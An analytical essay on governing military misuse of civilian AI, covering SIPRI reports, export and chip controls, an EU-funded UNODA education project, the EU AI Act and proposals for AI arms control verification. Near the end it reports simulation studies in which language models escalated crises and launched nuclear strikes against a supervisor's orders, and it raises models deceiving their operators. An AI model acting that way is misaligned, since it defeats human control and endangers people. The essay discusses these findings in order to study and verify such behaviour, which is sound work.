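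SIPRI's 2026 paper suggests that governments could name the uses that should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons, and publish guidance on when a dataset or model counts as "required". They could also add sensitive applications such as facial recognition to control lists, or extend military end-use controls to more countries and users. Guidance looks the most achievable because a single government can issue it. Common rules on autonomous weapons would need agreement among states, which they have failed to reach elsewhere.

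### Controls on computing power

The United States has focused much of its export control effort on hardware, which is easier to count than software. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights, or learned parameters, of some AI models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the requirement for weights applied only to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As with the deer-tracking software, publishing a model exempted it from control.

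In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce certain new requirements of that rule. Older chip controls stayed in force, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, they also cover chips sent to other countries for companies headquartered in China. A January 2026 rule eased some sales to China itself by allowing case-by-case decisions on chips such as Nvidia's H200 if exporters met strict conditions. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists independent testing and safeguards on remote access among these conditions.

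Remote access matters because a company can rent computing power without importing any chips. Chip controls limit computing power, which may slow a Chinese developer that wants to train a large model, but they do not restrict the publication of algorithms or require researchers to consider how others might use them.

### Research security

Universities now also face demands concerning research security. In May 2024 the EU's member states adopted a recommendation on three risks: the unwanted transfer of critical knowledge, foreign interference in research, and the use of research to suppress fundamental values. Héau counts at least eight European countries that have or are preparing a national policy. The Netherlands plans to screen foreign students and researchers in sensitive fields, and France restricts access to certain laboratories and computer systems.

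Research security overlaps with export control but is more closely tied to economic interests. Governments have used export controls largely to stop the spread of weapons, although they increasingly use them for national advantage too. The EU's non-binding recommendation defines critical knowledge partly by its importance for competitiveness, a definition that covers far more than any control list.

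Héau sees some benefits in linking the two. Universities could explain both sets of rules together, and export-control staff already know how to check a foreign partner. But she warns that economic goals could blur the international purpose of export controls. Unclear demands could also lead universities to drop harmless partnerships, and foreign staff could come under suspicion because of their nationality.

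The change of purpose is a serious problem for the 2020 proposal. A compliance officer working for peace and security should worry about a dangerous program whether its user is a rival, an ally or the country's own army, while one working for economic security may worry mainly about losing a lead to a competitor. If the same small office handles both tasks, the one with more political backing will probably get most of its time. Some academics also already suspect that security rules exist to serve national interests.

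### Building responsible innovation into the control regimes

*Reforming Export Control Regimes* (Blumfelde, 2026) proposes bringing the methods of responsible innovation into the four multilateral export control regimes, whereas the 2020 report proposes using compliance systems to support responsible innovation by researchers. States designed the regimes for physical goods and slower technical change, and the regimes have difficulty controlling software that spreads through global research networks.

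Blumfelde would keep the existing regimes and add forward-looking risk assessment, regular reviews and organised consultation with people outside government. This could correct a weakness of the 2020 approach, which requires researchers to work with the lists and definitions governments give them. Under her plan, a roboticist could warn officials about a new capability before it spread, or point out that a proposed threshold would cover every hobby drone.

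Better foresight would not settle disagreements among governments, however. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and Russia is a member. According to Héau, the regimes' members had discussed but not adopted some of the controls on emerging technologies that European countries later introduced on their own. When the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, it cited its "technological leadership position" as well as national security.

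Blumfelde's ideas may therefore help more with interpreting existing rules than with writing new ones. A national licensing authority could ask AI researchers how to apply the word "required" to a trained model and publish the answer without waiting for the other members of a regime to agree.

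## The recommendations and what followed

The 2020 report ends with key findings and two groups of recommendations, one for companies, research institutes and universities, and one for states and regional organisations. Boulanin and colleagues' central advice is that the arms control community, meaning the diplomats, officials and researchers who work on limiting weapons, should involve academia and industry in governing the risks of military AI through existing responsible-AI initiatives and export-control systems.

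### What the two groups have done since

Under this approach, companies, research institutes and universities look for risks to peace and security early in their work and act on what they find. The largest AI companies now do some of this through their safety frameworks, but they were reacting mainly to later events, so SIPRI's advice had little to do with it. Small firms and most universities have done much less.

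States and regional organisations write and enforce export-control law, and they can fund outreach to researchers. The European Union has funded a large outreach project, but SIPRI said in 2026 that it was still open to interpretation how multilateral export-control standards apply to AI algorithms, training data and models. A university trying to follow the 2020 advice would therefore still struggle to tell its AI researchers exactly what the law requires.

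GC REAIM, an international commission on responsible military AI that followed a 2023 summit in The Hague, based its main report on "responsibility by design", which means building ethical and legal compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development, and into the institutions around it. The idea is close to RRI, but the commission's work centres on military AI, while SIPRI's proposal also covers civilian researchers who may never deal with the military.

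### Early reception

SIPRI published the report ahead of a conference where it ran a session on AI. The speakers included the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons and people from the International Committee of the Red Cross, NATO and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme technological risks. Airbus was the only company SIPRI named, so the AI developers SIPRI hoped to reach with the report were hardly represented.

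Stanley-Lockman made the fullest early use of the report in March 2021, writing with small states in mind. She concluded that companies, universities and civil society all have to share the work of managing risk, since it arises throughout a technology's life. She looked for practical tools in the armed forces, which are used to strict legal procedures and dangerous equipment. Australian defence researchers, for example, had produced an ethics checklist, a risk matrix and a more formal documentation programme for high-risk AI systems. She thought civilian developers could keep similar records of who did what at each stage.

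Stanley-Lockman also wanted like-minded democracies to make responsible innovation their "added value" in technological competition and a basis for working together. That might give governments a stronger reason to fund it, but this purpose does not fit easily with arms control. The strategic risks in the 2020 report arise between rivals, and a practice that one bloc promotes as a mark of its own values will be harder to share with the other.

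Her commentary applies the report's ideas without testing them, as does Héau's later paper on research security, which draws on the report to discuss the role of export controls. Neither examines whether RRI has ever kept a civilian technology out of a weapon, although the report's main claim depends on it.

### The origins of the EU-funded project

On 18 November 2022 the EU's member states agreed to fund a three-year project to encourage responsible AI innovation in the interest of peace and security. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) provided about €1.78 million. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) was to run the project with SIPRI's support.

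The project clearly continues the work of the 2020 report, although the decision does not name the report as its source. In the Polish text of the decision, the Council of the European Union's *Decyzja Rady (WPZiB) 2022/2269* (2022), the annex refers only to earlier work by SIPRI and UNODA. According to the annex, that work had shown that responsible innovation could give civilian AI developers practical tools for regulating themselves, and had identified responsible-AI initiatives through which arms control specialists could reach those developers. Both points closely match the subject of the 2020 report. The annex also describes contact with science and engineering students as essential, a point that may owe more to UNODA, which had already tried smaller workshops with such students.

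Other documents support the connection. SIPRI's project page, *Responsible innovation in AI for peace and security*, starts from the same 2018 UN statement as the report and lists Boulanin and Brockmann among the staff. The reading list in UNODA's *Responsible AI and peace and security* begins with the 2020 report. It also links to a panel at the 2020 Stockholm Security Conference whose speakers included Charles Ovink, who later worked on the project for UNODA, and the roboticist Raja Chatila, who joined its advisory board. The 2020 report was very probably one of the project's main sources, along with UNODA's own teaching experience.

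The EU project had a narrower subject than the 2020 report, which had dealt with military use of AI in general, including by states. The Council limited the project to the "diversion and misuse" of civilian AI by "irresponsible actors", and the annex gives the example of Islamic State arming hobby drones in Syria. A government is unlikely to consider itself an irresponsible actor when it buys AI for its own army, so much of the strategic risk fell outside the project.

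The Council also ruled out "any new standards, principles or regulation", to stay out of areas that belong to the member states. This probably made the project easier to agree on. It also left the project with only education and persuasion as means.

### Workshops, teaching material and the handbook

In an essay for the Indian think tank ORF, Ovink explained why the project concentrated on education. In 2022 researchers revealed that they had adapted a model for predicting the toxicity of new drugs so that it designed poisonous molecules instead, and that it had suggested 40,000 in six hours. They published this as a warning. Ovink writes that such misuse is a well-recognised problem in the life sciences because scientists there have long been in contact with arms control experts. AI developers had no comparable contact, and some hesitated to join arms control discussions.

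UNODA and SIPRI carried out most of the planned activities in the planned numbers.

| Planned in 2022 | Carried out |
|---|---|
| Four regional workshops for students and educators | Malmö, Tallinn, Lisbon and Brussels, 2023–2024 |
| One international workshop on continuing the work | New York, May 2025 |
| Up to nine expert dialogues, two of them public | Seven dialogues and two public panels |
| Up to six roundtables with companies | Six |
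| A handbook | July 2025 |
| A report on the project's findings | November 2025 |

Each student workshop lasted two days. UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) describes seminars, live polls and exercises in which one team looked for ways to misuse a technology and another tried to prevent it. Participants also did their own risk assessments. The Malmö workshop had 24 participants from 17 countries, Tallinn had 18 from 13, and Lisbon had 18 from 11. They included students from China, Iran and the United States, which helps somewhat to keep responsible innovation from becoming a single bloc's project.

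The project's three workshops had sixty students in total, a tiny share of the people who study AI, so its reach depends mostly on teachers using its material. UNODA offers five teaching units, which cover AI's effects on peace and security, the international governance of technology, current AI governance, responsible AI, and examples of standards and tools.

Ovink, Boulanin and Jules Palayer wrote the *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* for individual readers and for educators who want to add the subject to their courses. The Council planned for it to include international law, export-control duties and templates for risk assessment. Planned podcast topics included export compliance, responsible publication and knowing one's customers. The project thus kept the 2020 idea of linking AI ethics with export compliance as a subject for teaching, but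 it was not set up to connect the ethics boards and compliance offices that would have to apply it.

The plan also called for surveys before and after the educational activities to demonstrate their value. These could measure whether students had learned something. Finding out whether the workshops reduced risk would have required following participants into their jobs to see whether they changed a design, delayed a release or turned away a customer, and the project was too short for that.

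The project had trouble reaching people outside Europe. The Council had intended a university in the EU and a prestigious one from another part of the world to host each regional workshop together, but the hosts UNODA names for all four workshops are in the EU. Participants from the Global South found it increasingly difficult to get visas. UNODA therefore asked for more time in October 2025, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) extended the project to 31 March 2026 without extra money. UNODA was to use the time partly for an activity in the Global South.

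### SIPRI's second report, from military to civilian AI

In November 2025 Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink published the project's main report, on civilian AI. They link the growing interest in this subject to the breakthrough in generative AI, but the Council had set the project's civilian focus twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the focus came at least partly from the terms of the funding.

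Boulanin and colleagues sort the risks of civilian AI by how they come about:

- **Misuse** means that somebody deliberately uses a technology in a harmful way that its makers did not intend. In August 2025, for instance, Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransom amounts and write threats.
- **Accidents** happen when the intended use has unintended effects. Chatbots that fill the internet with errors could leave people unable to trust official information during a crisis, and a government might then face public pressure to retaliate against the wrong country.
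- **Structural risks** come from the way AI development changes society and relations between states, even if nobody misuses a system and nothing breaks down.

Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that people can turn almost anything to violent ends, and give the example of Toyota, whose pick-up trucks became the favourite vehicles of Islamic State. They argue that the misuse of AI is still worth worrying about because AI makes sophisticated attacks possible for people without much skill or money, allows attackers to work on a much larger scale, and may create new ways of doing harm. This is convincing for deepfakes and cyberattacks, which used to require specialists. It is less convincing for their example of the drone maker DJI, which opposes military use of its products while armies in Ukraine fly them in great numbers. Like Toyota, DJI sells to the public and has only limited control over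 how its products are used.

The 2025 report also identifies a gap between diplomatic forums, none of which focused on the transfer of civilian AI to military use. That transfer is central to the case for involving civilian researchers. Negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact largely left out the question of how states or armed groups might turn civilian AI into weapons, because military matters were beyond its scope. The talks on autonomous weapons and the summits on responsible military AI concentrated on development within the military.

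### What the experts thought

Boulanin and colleagues consulted more than 200 experts from academia, industry, governments and international organisations. They held four roundtables with university teachers in addition to the workshops, dialogues and company roundtables. This is a broad base for describing how people in the field see the problem, though those who agree to attend such events are probably more interested in it than most.

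Their survey was much smaller. Experts rated their concern about different misuses of AI from zero to five and judged how generative AI changed political, digital and physical threats. Only eleven experts answered the question about physical attacks. No view had a majority, and two people changing their minds could have altered the result. The survey shows that informed people disagree, but it is weak evidence of how common each opinion is.

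Boulanin and colleagues think action can go ahead despite this disagreement, because responsible innovation can address the full range of risks. An ethics board can check a model for both bioterrorism and disinformation risks without first deciding which is the greater danger. But a small firm with the staff and money for only one kind of test still has to choose between them.

### Self-governance is not enough

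The largest change from the earlier work is in who should be responsible. In 2022 the case for the EU project presented responsible innovation as a way for AI developers to regulate themselves. Three years later, Boulanin and colleagues concluded that self-governance would not be enough and called AI risk management a "collective action problem". Each company bears the cost of its own caution, while everyone benefits. A firm that spends three months on extra tests may lose customers to one that does not, so even firms that would all prefer careful testing may skip it. Governments can change this by applying the same minimum standards to all firms.

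At a UN event that UNODA and SIPRI organised in October 2024, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, acknowledged the need for regulatory limits. Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory disputed the idea that innovation is fragile, which companies often use to argue against regulation.

The recommendations of 2025 address four groups instead of two:

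| Group | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Academia | Senior researchers set an example, and courses and peer review cover the effects of AI on society |
| Industry | Large companies explain how they assess risks and make independent evaluation safer for outsiders; small firms use existing guidance and outside help |
| States | Governments support education, build national facilities for independent testing and help small firms |
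| International organisations | They raise awareness among states, coordinate with one another and help countries pool their testing resources |

Safer conditions for independent evaluation would address one weakness of company frameworks, which is that outsiders can't check most of what companies say about their own tests. But the recommendations to states are mild given the problems the report describes. National testing facilities and free guidance will help firms that already want to be careful, while a firm that would rather not test its model can ignore both unless a law forbids it.

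### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU has such a law for some models. According to UNODA, Boulanin named the EU's AI Act among the significant recent advances in regulation at the October 2024 event. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the European Commission to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale or have it withdrawn, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, these powers go well beyond anything in the 2020 proposal. The Act also partly solves the collective action problem, because it applies to every provider that wants to sell in the EU.

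The Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that offers a general-purpose model to the public must still meet the rules for that model, even if an army also buys it. But if a defence contractor builds the model into a targeting system for that army alone, the Act does not cover that system. EU law therefore covers civilian AI that may later be put to military use, which is the focus of the 2025 report, but not the military use itself, with which SIPRI began in 2020.

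### Researchers as builders of arms control

In a position paper for a major machine-learning conference in 2026, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control research. They reason that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, but that it depends on verification, and nobody yet knows how to verify the behaviour of an advanced AI model.

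They illustrate the difference with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that let inspectors tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement shows whether a model will recommend a nuclear strike. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

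Fujimoto and Benz imagine two states that sign an agreement while each uses its own model to help make decisions. Neither could prove that its model would not deceive its operators or escalate a crisis. They cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action, though peaceful actions were more common. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not eliminate it. The models in both experiments are now old, and role-play differs from conditions in a real command centre. Still, the results support the narrower claim that a government could not reassure a rival just by saying that its model follows orders.

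The paper proposes three lines of research. The first is verification, including ways to let inspectors examine a model's code, training data or logs without exposing secrets. The second is cooperation between adversaries, for example through simulated negotiations. The third is detecting when people are gradually losing control of military decisions to machines. Here Fujimoto and Benz recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of five American missiles to be false and did not pass it on as an attack. They doubt whether an automated system would allow such disobedience.

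They favour measuring computing power for verification because inspectors can count it. They hypothesise that risk rises with computing power, and that the link is especially close in military systems, and they call for experiments to test this. There is reason to doubt it, because software that recognises vehicles for a small attack drone needs little computing power. A limit on computing power could therefore miss some of the weapons that worry people most.

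Fujimoto and Benz want some researchers to make arms control their research topic, whereas researchers who follow SIPRI's RRI approach examine their own projects and may have to give up a publication. The proposal fits academic incentives better, because researchers can publish an inspection method. It also addresses strategic risks, which a single laboratory's decisions about what to release do little to change.

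The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest case for Fujimoto and Benz's argument, and they discuss it openly. Decades of talks have not produced a formal verification system for it, because the research takes place in many private and public laboratories, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. All of this applies to AI too, and software is even harder to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz answer that these difficulties make the risks more urgent, which is a good reason to fund the research but isn't evidence that it will succeed.

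SIPRI's researchers also concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, and suggest confidence-building measures that states could use sooner. Governments could begin by telling one another more about their military AI programmes, without agreeing on limits or waiting for a reliable way to inspect a model.
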